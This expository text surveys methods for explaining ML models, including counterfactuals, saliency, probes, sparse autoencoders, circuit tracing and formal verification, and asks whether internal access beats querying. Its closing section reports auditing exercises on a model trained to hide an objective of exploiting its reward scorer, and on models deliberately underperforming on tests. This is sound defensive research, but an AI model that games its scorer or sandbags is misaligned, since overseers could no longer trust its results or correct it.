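Defenders of black-box methods point out that regulators and applicants can rarely see a model's weights, so they often have no other way to study it. They also note that a method that needs only queries works equally well on a neural network, a random forest or any model that replaces them. Ribeiro and colleagues add that people can compare very different models using the same kind of explanation.

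This defence is most convincing for counterfactual explanations, such as "if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, we would have offered you the loan". A correct counterfactual is a true statement about the model's behaviour, and anyone who can query the model can check it with a single run. It need not reveal trade secrets or require the applicant to understand the model. But it does not show how the model works. For example, the two XOR networks that add and subtract their inputs have identical counterfactuals for inputs of zeros and ones.

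Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by keeping the model fixed and changing the input. If x is the original input, y′ the desired output and f the model, they look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the output is from the target, and d measures how far the input has moved. A program repeats the search with increasing values of λ, which give the squared term more weight, until the output is close enough to the target. The search in the paper used an optimiser that needs gradients, and therefore access to the model's internals, but a slower search can work with queries alone.

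Their distance function is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data. A £5,000 change therefore counts for less if incomes vary widely. This distance tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

Wachter and colleagues illustrated the method with a small network of 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. When they used squared distances without adjusting for how much each feature varies, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the distance above, the search kept the grade averages the same and changed the exam scores.

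For the two Black students in the example, the counterfactuals also changed their race. One student would have needed to be white and to score 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This is direct evidence that the model's treatment of these students depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores race, since the white students' counterfactuals came from the same model and did not mention it.

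### Why there are many, and why they may not be advice

In the earlier points-table example, the lender refused an applicant who had 3 of the 5 points she needed. It would have approved her if she had had a steady job. It would also have approved her if she had had no missed payments. Both statements are true because they describe different hypothetical applications, and neither implies that its change is the only one that would work.

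Calling one counterfactual "the closest" requires deciding how many missed payments equal one job. The model does not contain this ratio, so whoever designs the explanation has to choose it. A lender could choose it so that the explanation mentions the missed payments and omits the job. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

The mathematically closest counterfactual is often not the one people want. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. A model of how people choose, based on a second study with 41 participants and realistic credit applications, predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy.

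A counterfactual that flips the output may still be useless as advice. It may require something impossible, such as becoming younger or erasing a payment missed last year. Counterfactuals also hold every other feature constant, but in practice changing one feature can change others. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may lose her points for years with the same employer and be refused again. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

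*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) distinguishes the nearest counterfactual from the action that would achieve the result with the least effort, counting its side effects. Finding that action requires knowing about cause and effect outside the model and what the particular person can do. The paper also cites evidence that a counterfactual may be worse than a list of important features if it doesn't fit the person's needs.

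Wachter and colleagues accept that their method ignores causes, but reply that treating the features separately makes sense if the applicant wants to check her file for mistakes. If the lender's records wrongly show a missed payment, she needs to know that she would have been approved without it, even though she could not have acted on this as advice.

An applicant who wants to contest a decision may need a different counterfactual from one who wants to reapply. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can generate the single right counterfactual for contesting a decision, and proposes letting people query the model several times with changes they choose. This raises problems, including privacy and the difficulty of knowing which changes to try, so the paper suggests that someone such as a case worker should help.

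## What can be learned from a network's internals?

An auditor who can read the hidden units can tell the two small XOR networks apart in one run, even though they give the same answers for all inputs of zeros and ones. On the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 in the adding network and 0 in the subtracting one. Larger networks have too many units to read this way, so researchers have developed white-box methods that range from measuring how the output responds to a tiny change to reconstructing the whole algorithm a network has learned.

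### Gradients and saliency maps

Training uses gradients to measure how each parameter affects the error. The same backward pass can also calculate how steeply the output rises or falls with each input. Backpropagation gives these slopes exactly after one run, whereas LIME has to estimate them from many. For an image classifier, setting each pixel's brightness by the size of its gradient produces a saliency map. If the classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, the snowy pixels may appear bright.

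A gradient describes only very small changes, though. Suppose part of a credit model computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the number of years in the current job. The result rises from 0 to 1 over the first year and then stays at 1. For an applicant with three years in her job, the gradient is 0, although the result would drop from 1 to 0 if she had just started.

Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. From a baseline of 0 years to an input of 3, the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. This recovers the missing point, but the result depends on the baseline, much as SHAP depends on its background data. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also covers integrated gradients, so in rich classes of models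 the method can't reliably predict how the output responds to a change in the input.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier, often a single unit, trained on a network's activations. A researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activations in one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. If the probe also predicts the labels of new inputs, the layer contains information about the labels that can be extracted with a weighted sum of its activations.

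In the XOR network, no single unit can compute from x1 and x2 whether the inputs differ, but a probe on the hidden layer can compute this as h1 − 2·h2. Comparing layers this way shows where a network makes information easy to use. The probe has to be simple, because a large one could compute XOR from the raw inputs by itself.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. The difference h1 − h2 is 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on the other three inputs, so a probe can detect perfectly whether at least one input is 1, but the XOR network never uses that difference. Similarly, a probe might recover applicants' sex from a hidden layer of a lender's model even if sex had no effect on anyone's score.

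### Swapping an activation

A researcher can test whether the network uses a piece of information by changing it and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, she runs the network on two inputs, replaces one activation in the first run with its value from the second, and then computes the rest of the first run. On (1, 1), the XOR network has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 and outputs 0. If she replaces h2 with its value on (1, 0), which is 0, the output rises to 2, so h2 was cancelling the count. In the lender's model, she could swap the part of the activations that the probe reads between a man's application and a woman's, and see whether the scores change.

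A related method, ablation, replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Both methods are experiments on the network, so unlike a probe, they can support claims about cause and effect. But a swap can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. The XOR network, for example, never outputs 2 on inputs of zeros and ones without a swap. A network's behaviour in such a state may not tell us much about its normal operation.

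A swap that has no effect can also mislead, because other units may carry the same information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons (a common term for units).

### Superposition

Units often respond to things that seem unrelated, which makes it harder to decide which activations to swap. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

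The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature is any property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Each feature has a pattern of activity across several units instead of its own unit.

Two activations can store three features if the patterns point in different directions:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

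To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the matching numbers in that feature's pattern, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the sums for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer reads 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A and B each register at only half strength. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two of them coincide in only about 0.03%, so sharing the two activations among three features causes little error overall.

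Someone who looked only at the second activation would see it rise for B, which might be "French", and fall for C, which might be "tax law". A network with hundreds of units has room for far more patterns than units, as long as the patterns are nearly at right angles to each other. Since 2022, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of papers and notes by the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, has included studies of this effect in small networks built for the purpose.

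### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a second network that converts the first network's activations x into a longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁·x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂·f + b₂

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two terms.

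For the three patterns above, an autoencoder could have three units with weights equal to A, B and C. Given (1, 0), it produces f = (1, 0, 0) and rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. When A and B occur together, it produces f = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuilds only half of each activation. Real autoencoders also make errors, and the part of the activations they fail to rebuild remains unexplained.

The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so a researcher usually looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, proposes a label, and tests it by turning the feature up or down. A good reconstruction shows that a few features are enough to approximate the activations, but the labels still have to be tested separately. Anthropic extracted features from a one-layer language model in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

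### Attribution graphs

Features are more useful if we know how they affect one another. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, while layers of ordinary units work on each list separately.

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes how to follow a computation through such a model. The researchers train a "cross-layer transcoder", which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate the ordinary units. They replace those units with it and run the resulting replacement model on a prompt, keeping the attention patterns from the original model's run. With the attention patterns fixed, they can calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. An attribution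 graph shows these contributions as links from the prompt, through the features, to the output.

Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the Texas features helped produce the answer, which a probe for "Texas" could not have established.

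The researchers say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from the successes. One reason for the failures is that a graph with fixed attention patterns shows what an attention head copied but not why it attended to that token, which for some prompts is the main thing to explain. In July 2025, the team published a method for tracing attention. Each graph still covers a single prompt, so it is a local explanation.

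### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have explained a few small networks almost completely. The best-known example adds two numbers modulo 113, so the correct answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It also learned to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly.

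We can picture the task on a circle with 113 evenly spaced points. Adding b means moving b points along, and moving 113 points returns us to the start, so the point we land on gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The network learned a version of this method, in which its first weights turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. It uses five angles w = 2πk/113, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which give five circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

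The attention heads and ReLU units then combine the coordinates of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output weights compare the result with every possible answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step is only a weighted sum. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the correct answer.

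A single circle would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the correct answer 37 scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998, because the two answers differ by 8 and 14 × 8 is only one short of 113. The network adds the scores from all five circles, which widens the gap. With equal weights, 37 would total 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the network's weights and activations. The combined output weights consist almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies k, with less than 0.55% left over. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores across all pairs and answers.

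The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. A network that gives each of the 113 possible answers equal probability has a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
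| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove all waves from the scores except those for the five values of k | 0.00000007 |

The network works slightly better with only the parts the explanation mentions, and worse than guessing without them. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story about a few units, because the explanation still held after almost everything else was removed.

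This account also partly explains grokking, the sudden late improvement on new examples, by showing that gradual changes inside the network come before it. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed during training with only the five circles, and how well it performed without them. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised the examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circle algorithm gradually formed, but performance on new pairs hardly changed. Weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero, then removed the memorised answers, and the loss on new pairs suddenly fell. The researchers still couldn't predict when this would happen, and their measurements apply only to small networks on this kind of task.

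### Another way to add

Other networks learn the same task with a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the "clock", because it works on the rim of the circle, and describes a "pizza" algorithm that works inside it. A pizza network first averages the positions of a and b, which gives the point halfway between them:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2)

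The same holds for the sines. The direction of this midpoint depends on half the sum, so the ReLU units have to double the angle. The final score for each c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm multiplies its inputs together, which is awkward for ReLU units. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The subtracting XOR network computes an absolute value in the same way.

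The two algorithms differ in the factor in front of the second cosine, which the clock's scores lack. If a and b are nearly opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so the factor is close to 0 and that circle contributes almost nothing. A tester who sees only the chosen answers could not tell two accurate networks apart.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the earlier researchers treated the ReLU layer as a black box. They tried every input to confirm that the layer doubles the angle, without explaining how. The paper explains the layer as a form of numerical integration, in which many units together approximate the area under a curve.

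*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In a simple case of the theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any whole number below 15. The circle with k = 14 barely separates answers that are 8 apart, so a position on it works like a rough remainder after division by 8. The other circles have different spacings, and only the correct answer fits them all. So whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail we include in its description.

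### Training networks to be readable

Reverse engineering a 512-unit layer took a great deal of manual work, even though people already knew the mathematics of the task. Another approach is to train language models that are easier to reverse engineer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

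They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, searched for a small circuit that could do it, using a program that replaced as many units as possible with their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task. The search didn't always find the smallest circuit, and the researchers had to remove some superfluous parts by hand. This fits Adolfi and colleagues' results on how hard minimal circuits are to find.

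One circuit closes strings. In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In an early layer, one unit detects either kind of mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

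Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the model should close a long enough nested list with one bracket too few. The researchers tested this prediction, and the model did fail, as did dense models of similar ability. Someone with only a printout of the weights would have had little hope of predicting this failure.

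The team interpreted three simple-looking circuits by hand, and each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues think it will be infeasible to build leading models this way. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark.

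*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. It succeeds for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but reports that this is not true of dense models.

### Reading words from the middle of a model

For large dense models, Anthropic introduced a less ambitious but widely applicable tool in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which builds on gradients. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how each number in one list responds to each number in another. The researchers calculate how the final residual stream, at the current token and later ones, responds to a small change at layer ℓ, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

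Jℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hℓ

A program reads an activation hℓ by multiplying it by Jℓ and applying the model's last step, which turns the result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such an activation tends to make the model produce, on average across many contexts. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it replied with only the count. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers suppressed the directions that the lens identifies, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning, so these directions contribute to that reasoning.

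The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Some of the noise comes from token positions with erratic gradients. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and gives little weight to groups with poor results.

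### Were single units readable all along?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata challenged the reason for using sparse autoencoders, offering the working hypothesis that most units were never arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped discover the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. According to a summary of the debate in *Media Monitor* (2026), the unit for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share.

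Cammarata thinks that a unit's new uses often grow out of its old ones. One unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the end result might think the uses were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90% of units have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata warns that such figures depend on what counts as "one thing".

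Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of its units raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the model's performance depends mostly on strong activations. The team then had AI agents write a short description of each unit. Given a description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the unit from random text. This test is easy, since a vague description might be enough to pass it. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the unit's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage from switching the unit off, where 100% is the most that such a repair could achieve.

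Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what units add to the output rather than what activates them. One unit in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two prompts that have little in common, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, units contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A unit that packs together unrelated features should push towards both whenever it is active, so the result is hard to reconcile with such packing. However, they read the contributions with the J-lens, so they may have missed concepts that have no single word.

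These results count against Hill's view that the search for meaningful units is misguided, but they don't explain the whole model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may both be reasonable, because knowing what each unit responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. In the addition network, for example, knowing that a unit follows a wave was only the first step in explaining how the network adds.

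The largest interpretability teams have turned to more immediate problems. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic's team now works on monitoring activations directly and on finding out why a model misbehaved in a particular case, neither of which requires a complete account of the network.

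## Does looking inside give truer answers than testing from outside?

Monitoring a model's activations, or using them to explain misbehaviour, is worthwhile only if the results are true and querying the model would not have produced them just as easily. Researchers have tested both conditions, and white-box methods have done worse than one might expect.

### When is an internal account correct?

A wrong account of a network's insides can still predict its outputs. For example, the small XOR network adds its inputs, but the claim that it compares them predicts the same outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations.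 Checking a single activation in the XOR network is enough to show that the comparison account is wrong.

Finding the correct account is much harder when nobody knows what to look for. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this on the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip running three video games and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Those transistors help with basic operations that the game happens to need, not with anything specific to Donkey Kong. The methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip is organised. Ablation can mislead in the same way on a neural network, because it shows that a task depends on a unit without showing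 what the unit does.

### Readable results from untrained networks

One simple check of an interpretability method is to run it on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method that shows what a trained network has learned should give very different results on it. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this with saliency maps for image classifiers. Plain gradients passed, but some popular methods gave almost the same maps after the researchers had randomised the weights. Such maps can still look convincing because they trace outlines that are already in the photograph, such as the outline of a bird.

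Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to sparse autoencoders. They replaced all the weights in language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random ones and trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model then described what each feature responded to. Each description was scored by how well a model could use it to tell which words in a text activated the feature. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks got similar scores. The scores fell to about chance only in a control experiment that fed the network fresh random noise for each occurrence of a word.

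Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The autoencoders may well have described the random networks correctly, but a high readability score is not evidence that a network has learned the concept named in a feature's label.

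In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could check which features the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

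The team also trained autoencoders on real language models, but froze some of the autoencoders' weights at random values or let their feature directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for readability and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model.

The second of those figures is less damning than it looks, because the limited-movement autoencoders could still have learned a good deal from the data. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That leaves room for a similarity of 0.6 with some direction learned from the data. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model tested typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The experiment is therefore stronger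 evidence against the scores than against the features.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared autoencoders with a simpler tool, linear probes, for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes restricted to autoencoder features, especially on kinds of prompt not in the training data. This result favours looking inside, since a probe also reads activations, but it suggests that translating the activations into readable features first loses useful information.

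### One network, 45,000 explanations

Circuits face a different problem, which is that many explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to try every possible sub-network, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

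They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that might carry them out. To test each match, they swapped activations and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total. Researchers usually use such interventions to show that an explanation is more than a plausible story, but here the tests did not single out one explanation.

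Two circuits in the same network can both be perfect. Suppose a network contains both of our small XOR networks, the one that adds its inputs and the one that subtracts them, and answers "different" if the sum of their outputs is above 0.5. If we remove either half, the other still gives the right answer for all zeros and ones, so each half is a perfect circuit even though the full network uses both.

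When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. We don't know how far these results apply to language models, because nobody can enumerate their circuits this way.

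*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published studies of the same model, which had learned an algorithmic task. Both gave apparently valid explanations, but the mechanisms they proposed are inconsistent with each other.

One response is that explanations need not be unique as long as they help us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But rival explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs someone has tested. The adding and subtracting XOR networks give different outputs at (0.5, 0.5), so an auditor who chose the wrong algorithm would predict the wrong output there.

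### Stricter tests

A circuit that gives the right answers on its own might not be what produces them in the full network. Researchers can check this by removing the circuit and seeing whether the network fails, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models. In the network with two halves, removing the adding half changes no answers, so the auditor learns that something else in the network can produce them too. Méloux and colleagues suggest the stricter requirement that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states or causally justify leaving some out.

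Most tests of circuits also use a limited sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. Their program places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gives both the same input, and asks verification software whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen amount δ. The circuit C passes if

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

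where G is the full network, x is a known input and ε sets how far from x the guarantee extends. A second guarantee concerns the parts outside the circuit, which researchers usually replace with fixed values. It requires the circuit to keep working for any values those parts could take on a whole region of inputs. In experiments on image-recognition networks, tiny changes to the input were enough to break circuits found by sampling.

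A guaranteed circuit may not be the only one that explains a network's output. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example of a network with six parts, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One part copies x2, another copies x1, and a third is 1 when x1 and x2 differ. The complete network always outputs x2. The first part alone reproduces this exactly, and so do the second and third together. Neither circuit contains an unnecessary part. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single extra unit is a good reason to choose the smaller circuit and dismiss an entirely different explanation.

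In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take criteria for choosing between rivals from the philosophy of science. They favour explanations that are simple, connect many observations and predict results that the researchers had not yet seen. A good explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that small edits to it make

log P(data | E) − k(E)

smaller, where E is the explanation and k(E) its complexity. Suppose an auditor claims that a lender's model refuses part-time workers, and then adds an exception for every part-time worker it turns out to have approved. The exceptions improve the fit to past cases, but each one adds complexity and none helps with the next applicant. These criteria give researchers something to argue about besides taste. They don't always settle the argument, since there are several ways to measure simplicity and they can rank explanations differently.

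### False in detail but still useful

An explanation might not need to be strictly true. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses the objection that methods such as LIME only rationalise a decision, because the simple model they build works quite differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher replies that idealised models in science have the same faults and still provide understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps us understand how real gases behave.

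This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect match. But physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, such as at very high pressures, and many explanations of networks come without that knowledge. A loan officer with a LIME explanation usually has no idea how different an applicant can be before the explanation fails. Simplified circuits have the same weakness unless someone has established where they hold, as the proofs by Hadad and colleagues do for small regions.

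Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a model does not explain the world. If a network predicts storms reliably, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on barometer readings, it does not follow that barometers cause storms. Better predictions and more faithful explanations would not reveal the cause, because neither involves checking how storms form. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but scientists need other evidence to test it. Likewise, a lender may discover that its model penalises people who move house often and still not know why those people default.

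### What extra access can add

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than queries. As Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) summarise the argument in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, queries reveal only failures that show up in the tests someone has constructed, while access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors search more widely and study the mechanisms behind a failure. Cyberey and colleagues say that most audits of language models still relied on queries alone at the start of 2026.

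An auditor with the weights can also send queries, so in principle the extra access can't make her answers worse. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on how much it can improve them. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of her information,

0 ≤ accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2)

Here, I is the information the tool's output provides about the model's answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from her queries and any explanation the model has given. If the queries have already revealed the model's rule, I is zero and the tool is useless. Real auditors don't use information perfectly, though, and a confusing tool can waste their time.

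### Bias that a simple input test missed

Cyberey and colleagues compared inside and outside tests for bias. They had language models make simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. For the outside test, they changed details such as the applicant's stated gender and compared the results. For the inside test, they removed gender from the prompt and changed the activations h directly:

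h′ = h − ρ·u + λ·v

The vector v is a direction in the activations that represents gender, which they found using sentences full of gender stereotypes. The vector u is v scaled to length 1, and subtracting ρ·u removes the gender signal already in the activations. They then varied λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) and measured how steeply the model's output changed.

In the outside test on the credit task, changing the stated gender shifted Llama 3.1's prediction of bad credit by less than 1%. The inside test gave a score of 5%, to the disadvantage of men. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the difference in conviction rates between Black and white defendants was about 2.5% in the outside test and 20% in the inside test. On the admissions and medical tasks, both tests found little bias in most models, so the inside test does not always show substantial bias.

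The outside test was also more sensitive to its wording. Saul-7B convicted Black defendants slightly more often than white ones when the researchers conveyed race through dialect, but 14.7 percentage points less often when they stated race explicitly. Two versions of the inside test showed bias in the same direction, but their scores were 19.7 and 4.6, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

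When Cyberey and colleagues put stronger implicit gender cues into the prompts, the outside test's results moved closer to those of the inside test. This suggests that the inside test had detected a real dependence on gender, but also that a better-designed outside test could have found it. The inside score measures how the model responds when someone changes its activations, not how many real applicants it would treat differently.

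### Finding planted secrets

Researchers can also train a model to hide something and test whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to investigate. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another exercise in 2025, queries were not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

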